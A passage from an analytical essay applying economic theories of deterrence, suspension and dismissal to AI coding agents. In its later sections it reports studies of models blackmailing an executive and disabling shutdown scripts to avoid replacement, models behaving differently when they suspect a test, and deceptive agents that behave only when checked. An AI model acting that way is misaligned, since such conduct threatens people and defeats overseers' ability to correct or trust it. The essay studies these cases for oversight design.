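Chen found that trust recovered more slowly than it formed. Models stopped most checks on a partner with a clean record within a few games. When the partner began with an error, checking fell only gradually, and for most models it had not fallen to the same level within eleven games. The effect varied widely between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked as much after one early error as if it had no history with the partner, but for Claude Sonnet 4.6 the error made no difference to the average number of checks. Errors that came after three good games also raised checking, from 1.33 to 2.51 checks a game for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 2.20 to 2.87 for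 Sonnet.

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro directed their checks at D, while the two Claude models rechecked the whole team, including teammates that had made no errors. If the software company's other agents reacted like the Claude models, one public post could slow down unrelated work.

Two errors in a row sometimes left more suspicion than two errors further apart, measured by the share of later checks aimed at D. When D was wrong in games 1 and 2, Sonnet aimed 57% of its later checks at D, compared with 24% when D was wrong in games 1 and 5. For Opus, the figures were 53% and 37%. The total number of checks hardly changed for either model. The pattern did not hold for Opus when the two errors came in games 4 and 5. It then aimed only 27% of its checks at D, a smaller share than after the separated errors.

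Chen suggests that agents carry their history as a compressed story, and that two errors close together make a clearer story than two far apart. This may not be a good way to judge a partner. A wrong line in a settings file can make an agent publish its results three nights in a row, which is one fault counted three times. Three such posts in different months, each with its own cause, would be stronger evidence about the agent.

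These results come from a small experiment. Chen ran each schedule of errors ten times per model, with five runs of the version in which D was always right. D never responded to what the others did, and the puzzles needed only one- and two-digit arithmetic. A partner that could change its behaviour to win back trust might get quite different reactions.

### Confidence can return without a repair

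Some of the delivery robots' long explanations described a repair, for example that staff had cleaned a smudged camera and the mistake would not happen again. Nobody had repaired the robots, and the next one was just as likely to fail, but these explanations sometimes restored trust.

The people who regained their trust were also making a mistake under the experiment's scoring. A successful delivery earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and steering by hand earned a guaranteed 30. With a 75% success rate, sending the robot earned 12.5 points on average (0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100). The robot would have had to succeed about 87% of the time to match steering by hand.

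Even a run of successes was weak evidence of how reliable the robot was. In the fitted model, a person in the low-trust state had about an even chance of returning to high trust after three successes in a row. A robot that succeeds 75% of the time has a 42% chance of three in a row, and one that succeeds 87% of the time has a 65% chance. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should therefore be only about 61% confident, after seeing three successes, that the robot was the better one.

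In the trust game, too, the promise led players to pass more money before the partner had done anything to deserve it, and the partner then returned $9 whether or not players had received a promise. Players could learn nothing about the partner's conduct from the promise, because the experimenters had fixed that conduct beforehand.

If the engineer notices after three weeks that she is again reading only four of the agent's forty weekly reports, her confidence is not evidence that the agent is safe. She needs to ask what has changed since the incident. The corrected line in the settings file, together with reruns in which the agent no longer publishes anything, would give her a reason for trust that does not depend on how she feels. A well-written apology and three weeks without an incident are much weaker reasons. An agent can write the apology whether or not anyone has fixed the fault,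 and a careless agent will often go three weeks without an incident, especially if it now has fewer chances to cause one.

Explanations are still useful when the principal can check them. The firefighting robot gave a true reason, and a player able to see the other end of the building could have confirmed it.

### Withdrawing too much

People can also cut their reliance too far. In a pilot for the hiring experiments, Kim and colleagues asked 71 students how willing they were to hire the applicant just before and just after she was accused of dishonesty. The unproven accusation lowered their willingness from 4.84 to 2.00 before she had replied. Clearing her name worked. In the main experiment, which used different students, those who learned that her denial was true rated her at 5.67. A company that discovers a false alarm should therefore tell everyone who heard about it.

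Lost reliance reduced earnings in the trust game. From round three, a player earned $9 by passing the money and $6 by keeping it. Schweitzer and colleagues projected that player and partner together would eventually earn $12.28 a round after the lies, compared with $16.72 without them, out of a possible $18. But calling the drop in reliance excessive takes some hindsight. Passing is worthwhile only if the partner is at least two-thirds likely to return the $9, and a player might reasonably think the odds were lower with a partner who had lied twice.

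Among the AI agents, Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the most and did worst. Across the games with a fallible D, it made 5.6 checks a game and survived 44% of the time, while GPT-5.1 made 1.9 and survived 84% of the time. Of Flash's deaths, 99% came in rounds when nobody volunteered a password. Chen concludes that checking everything is not safe where delay is harmful. That seems right for this game, in which an agent dies every time the team hesitates, but Flash was one of the two smaller models, and its indecision may have had causes other than distrust. The models that relied most readily did not always do best either. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost as well as GPT-5.1 when D was always right, but dropped to fifth of the six when D failed twice at the start.

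Withdrawal does the most harm when it stops the principal from learning more about the agent. In the delivery experiment, people in the low state who steered by hand stayed in the low state because they saw no deliveries that could have changed their minds. Schweitzer and colleagues avoided this by showing players the partner's choice even when they had kept their money, and they acknowledge that this made recovery easier than it often is in real life. The University of Michigan School of Information reports that Esterwood has the same concern about robots, which may improve but never get the chance to show it. The software company can avoid this problem by letting the agent keep writing reports that the engineer reads in full, which limits the damage the agent can do while still producing evidence about it.

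## How long a suspension must last to deter

Reading all of the agent's reports continues to provide evidence about its behavior, but it may not deter misconduct, since the agent keeps its job. If the problem is moral hazard, the company also needs to know how heavy a penalty is enough. Economists have worked this out for cartel members, employees and online sellers. Their models assume an agent that values its future work, which is doubtful for software. But they show what a suspension needs in order to deter, which makes it easier to assess whether one could deter a software agent.

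### Punishment that never ends

The harshest threat is never to deal with someone again after a single breach. Game theorists call this the *grim trigger*. James Friedman used it in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971) to explain how competing firms could keep to an agreement that no court would enforce. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) summarises his scheme, in which the firms all agree to produce less to keep the price high. Each could earn more by secretly selling extra, but if the price falls below the agreed level, the firms go back to ordinary competition for good. None of them gains by cheating as long as they care enough about later profits.

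If the firms can see exactly what is happening, nobody cheats and the punishment is never used. An unused punishment does no harm, so there is no reason to prefer a milder one.

That changes once honest conduct can look like cheating. If the price falls only because customers bought less that month, the firms permanently give up a profitable arrangement that all of them kept to. If the software company permanently dropped its coding agent after any alarm, and false alarms occurred in 2% of weeks, an agent that never misbehaved would last 50 weeks on average and have a 13% chance of lasting 100.

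The threat of permanent exclusion may also be hard to believe. The company would lose forty reports a week, so it has a reason to relent, and an agent that expects this has less reason to behave. In computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate, the grim trigger does poorly, and does worse when players sometimes misread each other's moves.

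### Punishment that ends after a fixed time

Green and Porter replaced the permanent punishment with a temporary one. In their model, firms can see the market price but not one another's output or the state of demand. They agree on a trigger price, and if the market price falls below it, they compete as usual for a set number of periods and then resume the agreement. Selling a little extra earns a firm more now but raises the chance of a price war, and the agreement holds when those two effects balance.

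In this model no firm ever cheats, but price wars still break out whenever demand is weak. Green and Porter give the example of an industry with a 2.5% chance of a price war starting in any normal week. Each war lasts ten weeks, so the firms spend about a fifth of their time punishing one another. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s, which Green and Porter think may have worked this way.

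The firms in the model know that weak demand caused the low price. They punish anyway, because if they ignored low prices, each of them could safely sell extra and the agreement would collapse. After an alarm, the software company could be tempted to reason that no agent would risk its job for so little, conclude that the alarm was false and lift the suspension. An agent that expected this would have nothing to fear from breaking the rule. But the company can lift the suspension without weakening the threat if a server log shows that a colleague moved the file, as long as an agent that really broke the rule could not produce the same log.

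The company's problem is also easier than the cartel's, because it can suspend one agent and leave the others working. The firms in Green and Porter's model can't single out a suspected cheat, so they all suffer in a price war.

### The shortest suspension that works

Suppose the coding agent values each week of work at 1 and could gain a further 3 by breaking a rule. Its discount factor is 0.95 a week. The company catches every breach, but it also raises a false alarm in 2% of the weeks when the agent breaks no rule. After a breach or a false alarm, it suspends the agent for *T* weeks.

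Let *V* be the value today, at the start of a working week, of the whole future of an agent that always keeps the rules. The agent gets 1 this week. With a probability of 98% it also works next week, when its future is again worth *V*, or 0.95 × *V* today. With a probability of 2% it sits out *T* weeks first, which shrinks that amount by a further factor of 0.95^*T*. So

V = 1 + (0.95 × 0.98 × V) + (0.95 × 0.02 × 0.95^T × V),

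which rearranges to

V = 1 / (1 − 0.931 − 0.019 × 0.95^T).

An agent that breaks the rule gains 3 and gives up its 98% chance of carrying on without a break. It therefore keeps the rule if

3 ≤ 0.95 × 0.98 × (1 − 0.95^T) × V.

This is Green and Porter's equation for a cartel member, with the payoff set to 1 for a working week and 0 for a suspended one.

| Length of suspension | Cost of a breach to the agent | V |
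|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.91 | 19.6 |
| 2 weeks | 1.75 | 19.3 |
| 3 weeks | 2.52 | 19.0 |
| 4 weeks | 3.23 | 18.7 |
| Permanent | 13.49 | 14.5 |

The shortest suspension that deters the agent is four weeks. The agent loses less than 3 from a three-week suspension because it discounts future weeks and might have lost some of them to a false alarm anyway.

If the company never raised false alarms, *V* would be 20. False alarms reduce *V* for a well-behaved agent by about 7% under the four-week rule and by more than a quarter under the permanent rule. The company also loses the agent's work while it is suspended. The permanent rule would deter an agent that stood to gain as much as 13, but the extra deterrence is unnecessary if the largest possible gain is 3.

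The answer changes with the assumptions, as the next table shows. Each row changes one of them and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Shortest suspension that deters |
|---|---|
| None | 4 weeks |
| False alarms in 10% of weeks | 6 weeks |
| Discount factor of 0.9 | 5 weeks |
| Discount factor of 0.8 | 8 weeks |
| Discount factor of 0.75 | None, not even a permanent one |
| Company catches half of all breaches | 10 weeks |
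| Company catches a fifth of all breaches | None, not even a permanent one |

The two rows in which no suspension deters matter most in practice. A discount factor of 0.75 would fit an agent that the company will probably replace within a month or so, and no suspension can deter an agent with so little future to lose. A suspension also cannot make up for poor detection. With the original discount factor, even permanent exclusion deters only if the company catches at least 24% of breaches.

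Acting on weaker evidence catches more breaches but also raises more false alarms. Suppose the company demands much stronger evidence before it suspends, so that it catches only 60% of breaches but raises a false alarm in one week out of 1,000. It then needs a suspension of seven weeks instead of four, but a well-behaved agent is almost never suspended, and *V* rises to 19.9. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti found something similar for cartels in *Optimal Cartel Equilibria with Imperfect Monitoring* (1986), where mild punishments triggered by weak evidence generally do worse than severe ones reserved for strong evidence.

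The company can also reduce what the agent stands to gain. If narrower permissions cut the gain from 3 to 1.5, a two-week suspension is enough. This may be the least disruptive of the three measures, since the agent can keep working under the narrower permissions.

### Judging a stretch of work

A company that suspends after every alarm ignores the agent's other results. Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, proposed judging the agent over a longer stretch. In his model, the principal sees only whether each task succeeds, which depends partly on effort and partly on luck. The principal pays the same wage for a fixed number of periods, regardless of the results, and then counts the successes. If the total is no more than a set margin below what good effort would produce on average, a new review period begins. Otherwise, the two sides first go through a penalty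 phase, in which each acts as it would in a one-off deal.

Longer reviews make luck matter less. Radner lets the margin for falling short grow with the length of the review, but less than proportionally, so an honest agent almost never fails and a persistently lazy one almost always does. He proves that if both sides are patient enough, they can come as close as they like to the best result possible if effort were visible.

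Suppose the coding agent does 100 tasks between reviews, and an automatic monitor wrongly flags 2% of the tasks in which the agent follows the rules. If one flag triggered a suspension, an agent that never breaks the rules would have an 87% chance of being suspended at least once per 100 tasks. If the company allows up to six flags between reviews, that agent fails only about one review in 250. If the monitor catches every breach, an agent that breaks a rule in 10% of its tasks fails 96% of its reviews.

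The scheme's weakness is that the agent can also track its own record. Radner notes that an agent has no reason to work for the rest of the review once it has met its quota or can no longer reach it. A coding agent with a clean record after 94 tasks could break the rules in the last six and still pass. One with seven flags by task 40 has already failed, so further violations in the remaining 60 would not change the result. To stop agents from giving up, Radner suggests making the penalty phase longer the further they fall short. Coasting matters more when the faults are serious. An allowance of six makes sense for late reports but not for leaked customer data, which needs a separate response.

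Radner's proof also assumes that luck in one period is independent of luck in the next. He says the proof would not generally work if the agent learned something at the outset that kept affecting the results. A hidden type is information of this kind, so his scheme can motivate a known agent but does not show the company what kind of agent it has.

More recently, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, compared schemes of this kind, in which the principal keeps the performance signals private, with schemes in which both sides see them. They call the gains from private reviews "small" under certain conditions. As the players become more patient, the remaining inefficiency shrinks at the same order under both schemes. This weakens the company's case for a complicated review, but not the case against suspending an agent over a single weak signal.

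### When a suspended agent can come back under a new name

Online marketplaces have the same problem on a large scale. In *Efficiency and Robustness of Binary Feedback Mechanisms in Trading Environments*, Dellarocas (2003) modelled a seller on a site like eBay. Buyers pay first, and the seller then decides whether to make the effort to deliver what it promised. Even a careful seller sometimes delivers a bad item, for example because the post damages it. Buyers rate their purchases good or bad, and the site shows how many of the seller's most recent sales were rated bad.

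Dellarocas's buyers offer a seller with bad ratings less money instead of excluding it, which has a similar effect to a partial suspension. They cannot tell cheating from bad luck and have to pay less in either case, or the seller would have no reason to try. In one of his examples, a careful seller delivers a bad item 10% of the time and a cheat always does. Effort costs 1, and buyers would pay 1.5 for an item they knew to be good. A seller whom buyers trusted completely would make 0.35 per sale. Under the rating system it makes at most 0.24, so unlucky ratings destroy about a third of the profit. Dellarocas's later paper, *Reputation Mechanism Design in Online Trading Environments with Pure Moral Hazard* (2005), also ties the loss to the chance that an honest seller gets an unfair rating.

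A longer record does not reduce this loss. If buyers value good items highly enough, a site that shows only the latest rating can do as well as one that publishes the whole history. The site also does best to treat missing ratings as good ones. Both results are about deterrence alone, since everybody in the model already knows what the seller is like and learns nothing more from old ratings. A principal that is trying to work out an agent's type should instead keep the old records, and should not count a week in which nobody checked as a clean one.

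Bad ratings stop working if a seller can register again under a new name, because every seller would cheat and come back with a clean record. Dellarocas proposes starting all newcomers with the worst possible record and letting them work their way up. This disadvantages honest newcomers, but least when the record covers only the latest sale.

AI developers often release new versions, so the same gap could arise with no intention to deceive. If the software company suspends one version for four weeks but gives its successor full permissions as soon as it arrives, the suspension has very little effect on the developer. The company could put every new version on the restricted terms until that version has its own record. That also makes sense if the new version really is different, because the company then knows even less about it.

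### Leaving a reason to stop and own up

Another drawback of permanent exclusion is that it gives agents that have already broken a rule less reason to avoid a worse violation. George Stigler described this problem in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970). If the penalty for a small theft is as heavy as the penalty for a large one, a thief may as well take more. Stigler called the effect of a heavier penalty for the worse offence *marginal deterrence*.

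Suppose the coding agent has posted the results publicly and expects the company to notice. Under the permanent rule it will lose 13.49 whatever it does next. Deleting the log entry, or copying the customer database while it still has access, adds nothing to the penalty and may help it escape. If the rule is instead four weeks for the post and twelve if the agent also tampers with the log, it has a reason to leave the log alone. The principal should therefore not use its heaviest penalty on the first offence. The finding that severe penalties on strong evidence work best is about a single kind of breach, and a principal that faces several kinds needs to save heavier penalties for the worst.

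Evidence from eBay fits the theory, but it also fits other explanations. Cabral and Hortaçsu (2006), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed individual sellers and found that after the first bad rating, a seller's weekly sales went from growing by 7% to shrinking by 7%. Later bad ratings arrived 25% faster than the first and did much less damage. Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave, and sellers received more bad ratings just before leaving than their lifetime average. They may have stopped trying because they had little left to lose, or problems in their businesses may have caused both the bad ratings and the departures.

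A principal can encourage an agent to report its own violations without weakening deterrence. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) show how in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. The authority offers anyone who reports their own offence a guaranteed penalty slightly below the one they would face on average if they kept quiet. Offenders then prefer to report, the offence is hardly more attractive than before, and the authority no longer has to investigate the people who came forward.

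In the coding agent's case, suppose the company catches half of all hidden breaches and suspends the agent for twelve weeks when it does. The agent then loses 3.57 on average if it tries to hide a breach. If the company suspends it for only five weeks when it reports the breach itself, it loses 3.51. Both losses exceed the gain of 3, so the agent has no reason to break the rule, and if it has already broken it, it does slightly better by reporting the breach. The company must stop offering the shorter suspension once it has raised an alarm. Otherwise the agent would wait to see whether anyone noticed, and confess only if someone did.

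The closest counterpart in AI is a training method that OpenAI described in *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025). After its main answer, the model writes a confession, which lists the instructions it was supposed to follow and reports whether it followed them. A separate grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing the model admits there lowers the score for its main answer. In tests designed to bring out bad behaviour, a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained this way broke its instructions and then failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases on average.

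This resembles an amnesty more than it does Kaplow and Shavell's scheme, in which people who report themselves still pay. OpenAI says the method reveals bad behaviour but does not prevent it. The method also depends on the model noticing what it did wrong, so an agent that never realised the site was public has nothing to confess. OpenAI tested a model whose training gave it no reason to hide anything in the confession. An agent that reads in its instructions that the company will suspend it for what it admits may have such a reason. A company that wants honest reports from that agent has good reason to keep the penalty for a reported mistake very small.

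### Whether an AI agent has anything to lose

These calculations all assume an agent that values each working week at 1. Some tests in 2025 seemed to show that language models do care about being kept in use. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright, Larson and colleagues put 16 models from several developers in charge of a fictional company's email. In one scenario the model learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it at five that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. Such behaviour largely disappeared when the model faced neither replacement nor a conflict with the company's goals.

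These situations were artificial and left the model few other ways to avoid replacement. Claude Opus 4 also resorted to blackmail more often when it stated that the situation was real (55% of runs) than when it stated that it was a test (6.5%). An explicit instruction not to do such things reduced its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

Closer study made the results of another set of tests less clear. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that a script would shut the computer down partway through. Some models disabled the script, most notably OpenAI's o3. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind, in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), suspected that the models were only trying to finish the problems, as they had been told to. When the two researchers added that the shutdown instruction took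 priority, the resistance stopped in every model they tested. Palisade's researchers Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish replied in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) with more experiments, in which several models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, still sometimes interfered with the script after being explicitly told not to. They also reported more resistance when the model was told it would never run again.

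Later models have done better on the blackmail scenarios, but it is hard to know what this shows. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) that the model almost never misbehaved in these scenarios, but often remarked that it was probably in a test. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, some of the bad behaviour came back.

The tests show that text about replacement can change what a model does. They do not show that the model places a steady value on continued use and weighs it against the gain from a breach, as the deterrence calculation requires. A model may be acting out a story in which an AI fights for its life, or it may want to finish a task that replacement would interrupt. Whatever the reason, the threat often provoked misbehavior instead of deterring it, and the models that reacted most strongly attacked whoever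 made the threat. A company whose coding agent holds real permissions should therefore withdraw them before explaining the suspension. Anthropic has tried to lower the stakes of replacement. In November 2025 it committed to keeping the weights of its publicly released models after retiring them, partly because some models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement.

Deterrence in the economic sense happens within a task. The agent expects a breach to bring a suspension, because it has read or remembers the rule, and so decides against the breach. Training makes breaches less common even if the model neither expects a low score nor minds it. If a developer gives a low score to a run in which the model published private data, training changes the weights so that the model does such things less often.

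Suspending an agent does not change its model's weights. An agent that returns after four weeks usually has no memory of the gap unless someone has written it into the agent's instructions, and copies working elsewhere during the suspension lose nothing. Kolt doubts that penalties work on agents that want neither money nor freedom, and that doubt applies fully to suspension. A suspension can lead to selection against breaches if the developer receives the logs and trains on them. But training can penalise only the breaches that somebody found, so it may teach the model to avoid detection as well as breaches.

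On this view, suspending an AI agent does nothing except protect the company while it finds out what went wrong, so the suspension should last until the company has finished the diagnosis and checked the repair. Suppose an engineer corrects the settings file on a Tuesday, and by Wednesday 200 reruns have produced no public posts. If the company enforced the rest of a four-week suspension, it would lose about 140 reports and learn nothing from the wait.

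The developer, unlike the agent, clearly has customers to lose. The calculation fits it rather well if 1 is a month's profit from the customer and 3 is what the developer saves by skipping a test before release. Four months without fees would then be enough. But one test covers all the developer's customers, so the threat of losing one customer's fees will do little to deter it unless others hear of the incident and react too.

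The company can still deter the developer through its contract. The contract could say that the developer forfeits four months' fees after a serious breach, or a smaller amount if it reports the fault first. Some contracts go further and set termination as the penalty. The agent could then return as soon as the engineer has verified the repair, because the suspension would no longer have to be long enough to punish anyone.

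## Deciding whether to end the relationship for good

Penalties may make another breach less likely, but the software company still has to decide whether to take the agent back. The decision depends on the value of the agent's work, the damage it could still do, and what else could do the job.

### The break-even rule

Suppose the coding agent's work is worth 100 a day and an engineer's checks cost 20 a day. Each day there is a 1% chance that the agent attempts an unsanctioned action. The checks stop 90% of these attempts, and one that gets through costs 50,000. If the company takes the agent back with checks, it can expect to gain each day

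100 − 20 − (0.01 × 0.1 × 50,000) = 30.

If it takes the agent back without checks, it can expect 100 − (0.01 × 50,000) = −400, a loss of 400 a day.

Let *v* be the daily value of the work, *c* the cost of checking, *p* the daily chance of an unsanctioned action, *s* the share that the checks stop, *L* the loss from one that gets through, and *a* the daily yield of the best alternative. Reinstatement with checks then pays if

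v − c − p × (1 − s) × L > a.

If the company would simply go without the work, *a* is 0. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Return with checks | Return without checks | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | −400 | Return with checks |
| A substitute yields 80 | 30 | −400 | Use the substitute |
| Loss of 5 million | −4,920 | −49,900 | Do not reinstate |
| Loss of 2,000 | 78 | 80 | Return without checks |
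| Daily chance of 0.1% | 75 | 50 | Return with checks |
| Checks stop 80% | −20 | −400 | Do not reinstate |

Because the substitute would earn the company more, ending the relationship for good is right even though the old agent would still be profitable. But switching usually costs something. If it costs 3,000 and the substitute earns an extra 50 a day, the company needs 60 days to recover the cost, so switching isn't worthwhile for a project that ends next month.

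The original answer also has little margin for error. Reinstatement is no longer financially worthwhile if the checks catch less than 84% of attempts, and most companies know the cost of their checks far better than the catch rate. With a loss of 5 million, the checks would have to stop more than 99.84% of attempts. To be 95% confident of that, the engineer would have to stage about 1,900 violations and see the checks stop every one.

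The rule leaves out the damage from the first incident because the company has lost that money whatever it decides. The incident matters only as evidence about *p*, *s* and *L*.

The agent's type matters because checks work less well against an agent that looks for gaps in them. Suppose the checks stop only half of a deceptive agent's attempts, so that reinstating an agent known to be deceptive would lose the company 170 a day. If the probability of deception is *d*, reinstatement yields 30 − 200*d* a day on average, which is positive only when *d* is below 15%. In the earlier diagnosis, the probability of deception was 4% given the public post alone and 62% given both the post and its concealment. Reinstating the agent would gain the company 22 a day in the first case and lose it 94 a day in the second.

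### When permanence is justified

A negative figure is a reason not to take the agent back today. Ending the relationship for good makes sense only if further evidence is unlikely to change that decision, or if gathering it would cost more than the agent is worth.

Irreversible harm can justify ending the relationship for good, and the average loss can understate the case for doing so. A company that loses 50,000 once every few years can make up the loss from its earnings in between, but it could not recover from a leak of customers' medical records that forced it to close. Since an agent without access to the records cannot leak them, the company may need to exclude it permanently only from that job, and can still consider it for others.

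Deception is a stronger reason to exclude an agent from everything, because good conduct afterwards may prove nothing. Suppose the agent that hid its post, with a 62% probability of deception, does 100 tasks that it expects someone to check. A careless agent that slips in 5% of tasks has a 0.6% chance of a clean record, a sound agent has a 90% chance, and a deceptive agent that behaves whenever it expects a check is certain to have one. A clean record would therefore raise the probability of deception to about 95%, because it almost rules out carelessness, the main innocent explanation. To become more confident in the agent, the company would need another kind of evidence, such as tests that the agent could not recognise or a developer's finding about how the behaviour arose.

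Sometimes no workable check exists. If the engineer needs 80 a day to check the work properly, reinstatement yields −30. There is also effectively no workable check when nobody can judge the work until long after the damage is done, as with a subtle weakness in security software.

A company is justified in ending the relationship if a replacement is cheap, even if the agent did nothing wrong. It should then describe the decision as a change of supplier, because other customers may otherwise think the company found misconduct and stop using a sound agent.

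### When it wastes value

Ending the relationship for good wastes the most when the alarm is likely to be false, and nearly half of the alarms were false in the earlier example of an automatic monitor. Suppose an innocent agent would be worth 75 a day and a guilty one, being deceptive, would lose 170 a day. If the two are equally likely, reinstatement loses 47.5 a day on average, so a company that had to choose immediately would drop the agent. If the company can spend 500 to find out which it has, it can keep the agent only if it is innocent. That is worth 37.5 a day on average, which recovers the 500 in about two weeks.

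Ending the relationship also wastes value if someone can fix the cause. Suppose a repair costing 2,000 lowers the daily chance of an unsanctioned action from 1% to 0.1%. The repaired agent, with checks, then yields 75 a day. A substitute yields 80 but costs 3,000 to install, so the company would need 200 days to recover the extra 1,000. After a repair, the company can still use what it has learned about the agent's habits, while a substitute may have faults that nobody there has seen.

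The figure of 80 for the substitute is optimistic. An agent with the same value and the same checks yields that much (100 − 20) only if it never does anything unsanctioned. If the substitute is another product built on the same model, and the fault lies in the model's weights, it will yield 30 like its predecessor, after the company has paid 3,000 for the move. Even a 50% chance of a shared fault cuts the expected gain from switching to 25 a day. Before switching, the company should run the failed task on the substitute with the same broken settings file.

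A replacement can also be the old agent under a new name, as when an online seller registers again. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick concluded, much as Dellarocas did, that newcomers should "pay their dues" until they have a record. They proved that when names are free and participants occasionally make mistakes, no other arrangement sustains significantly more cooperation. They also considered entry fees, which shut out people with little to gain, and free names that their holders can't replace.

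A vendor can also put new weights behind an old product name, so a ban should name whatever the diagnosis found at fault rather than the product.

### Why good contracts can still end badly

Contract theorists have shown that the best available contract may include ending a valuable relationship, because that possibility gives the agent a reason to work. Under the break-even rule, such an ending would be a mistake.

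*Contracting with Repeated Moral Hazard and Private Evaluations* (Fuchs, 2005) studies a principal, such as a manager, who alone sees how good the work is. If effort costs a contractor 1 per job and raises the chance of a good result from 50% to 90%, a bad result must cost the contractor at least 2.5 to make effort worthwhile, since 0.4 × 2.5 = 1. But if the manager keeps the 2.5, he gains by calling every result bad. The contractor must therefore lose the money without the manager gaining it. Fuchs mentions baseball teams that fine their players and give the proceeds to charity. Ending the relationship can also serve as the penalty, because it destroys value for both sides.

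In this example, the expected waste is 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25 per job. Fuchs found that the principal can spread this waste over several jobs by judging them together and punishing only if all of them go badly. For three jobs, the penalty must be 250, but the chance of three bad results is one in 1,000, so the expected waste is 0.25 in total instead of 0.75. However, a dismissal can destroy only as much as the relationship is worth, which limits how many jobs the principal can judge together.

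Making a vendor forfeit fees after a serious breach works well if a server log proves the breach. But if the breach is a matter of the company's own opinion, such as poor judgement in the reports, a company that keeps the fee has a reason to find fault. It could instead give the money away, or hire two vendors and promise a fixed bonus to the better one. Fuchs discusses such tournaments as a way to avoid the waste of giving money away, since the principal pays the same amount whoever wins. Fuchs also found that the principal need not give any feedback before dismissing an agent whose abilities everyone knows, but that would be poor advice for an agent that somebody hopes to repair.

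Termination can be part of the best contract even when both sides see the results. *A Continuous-Time Version of the Principal-Agent Problem* (Sannikov, 2007) models a relationship in which results depend partly on the agent's effort and partly on luck. The contract tracks how much future benefit the agent is still promised, and this amount rises with good results and falls with bad ones. If a run of bad results brings it to zero, the principal has nothing left to take away, and the relationship ends. Sannikov describes this ending as inefficient. To make it less likely, the principal pays the agent nothing when the promised amount is low and promises more later, which raises the amount again. This cannot remove the risk, because the agent's effort depends on the promised amount moving with results.

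The principal can also end the relationship by retiring the agent on a pension when the account grows so large that motivating the agent costs too much. Possamaï and Touzi (2020), in *Is there a Golden Parachute in Sannikov's principal—agent problem?*, corrected this part of the theory and showed that such a retirement is optimal only in certain circumstances.

Sannikov assumed that a principal does better to dismiss an agent with an empty account than to suspend it. In *Termination as an incentive device*, Grochulski and Zhang (2023) found that this depends on what each side could do elsewhere. In their model, a suspended agent does no work and gets no pay. It stays only because the contract promises it at least as much as it could get by leaving, and the promised amount has to grow with interest while the agent is unpaid. As that amount grows, the agent has something to lose again, so the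 principal can put it back to work.

The speed of this recovery depends on the agent's alternatives. Suppose the interest rate is 10% a year and the agent must have 5 more than its outside option before the incentives work again. An agent that could get 100 elsewhere reaches 105 in about six months. One that could get only 10 needs about four years to reach 15, and one with no alternative never recovers. But an agent with very good alternatives is too expensive to keep. Suspension is therefore better than termination when the agent's alternatives are moderate and the agent is hard to replace. Grochulski and Zhang predict suspensions in mid-level skilled jobs and dismissals at the bottom and top of the scale. They also found that a small change in either side's alternatives can switch the best policy from one to the other, so two similar jobs can end very differently.

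An AI agent has no alternative employment, so on this account a suspension would not restore anything for it to lose. A vendor with other customers is closer to the mid-level worker. The account applies directly to the company, which has less reason to wait for anyone to recover if it has a good substitute.

An agent close to dismissal may also gamble. *(Bad) Reputation in Relational Contracting* (Deb, Pai and Mitchell, 2020) describes a scientist at a drug company who recommends an expensive trial that will probably fail, because they need a success to keep their job. In the paper's model, the agent knows whether it is able or useless and wants to be used for as long as possible. Only a success can prove that it is able. If the able agent's gambles would lose the principal too much, even a slight doubt about whether the agent is able can stop the principal from ever using it.

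One proposed remedy for an agent that gambles to save its job is to give it two periods in which to succeed. If it fails in both, it gets one more period and then has to leave, even if it succeeds in that last period. Since success can no longer save its job, it has no reason to gamble, and the principal benefits from its honest judgement. The drawback is that the principal sometimes dismisses an agent that has just proved its worth. Term limits for politicians may work in the same way. The remedy depends on the agent wanting nothing except continued use, because a known end date also removes the threat of dismissal that might restrain an agent with other goals.

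For the software company, the risk comes mainly from the vendor. A vendor that is told "one more chance, and show us something impressive" may loosen the agent's restrictions to get an impressive result. The company should make reinstatement depend on the agent committing no violations and give no extra credit for impressive work.

### How an agent can lose its autonomy over time

Relationships between principals and agents can also deteriorate without a scandal. *The Burden of Past Promises* (Li, Matouschek and Powell, 2014) explains this with an owner who lets an employee choose projects. Suppose the owner's favourite project pays her 4 and him 1, his favourite pays him 4 and her 1, and a safe project that she can choose herself pays them 2 each. Her favourite is available only half the time, and only he knows when. If he chooses it whenever he can and his own otherwise, she averages 2.5,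 which is more than the safe project pays her. But when he chooses his own favourite, she cannot tell whether hers was unavailable or he betrayed her.

In Li and colleagues' model, an owner cannot pay her employee bonuses, so she rewards him with freedom to make decisions. She delegates to him and keeps track of his choices. If he chooses her project often enough, she eventually gives him permanent control. He then always chooses the project he prefers, and her profit falls to 1. If he chooses hers too rarely, she either takes the decisions back for good and earns 2, or ends the relationship and earns nothing. Her profit falls in all three cases. The owner delays both reward and punishment for as long as possible and then makes them permanent, which Li and colleagues contrast with Green and Porter's cartels, where cooperation and punishment alternate. Which ending she reaches depends partly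 on luck, since an honest employee may happen to get few chances to choose her project.

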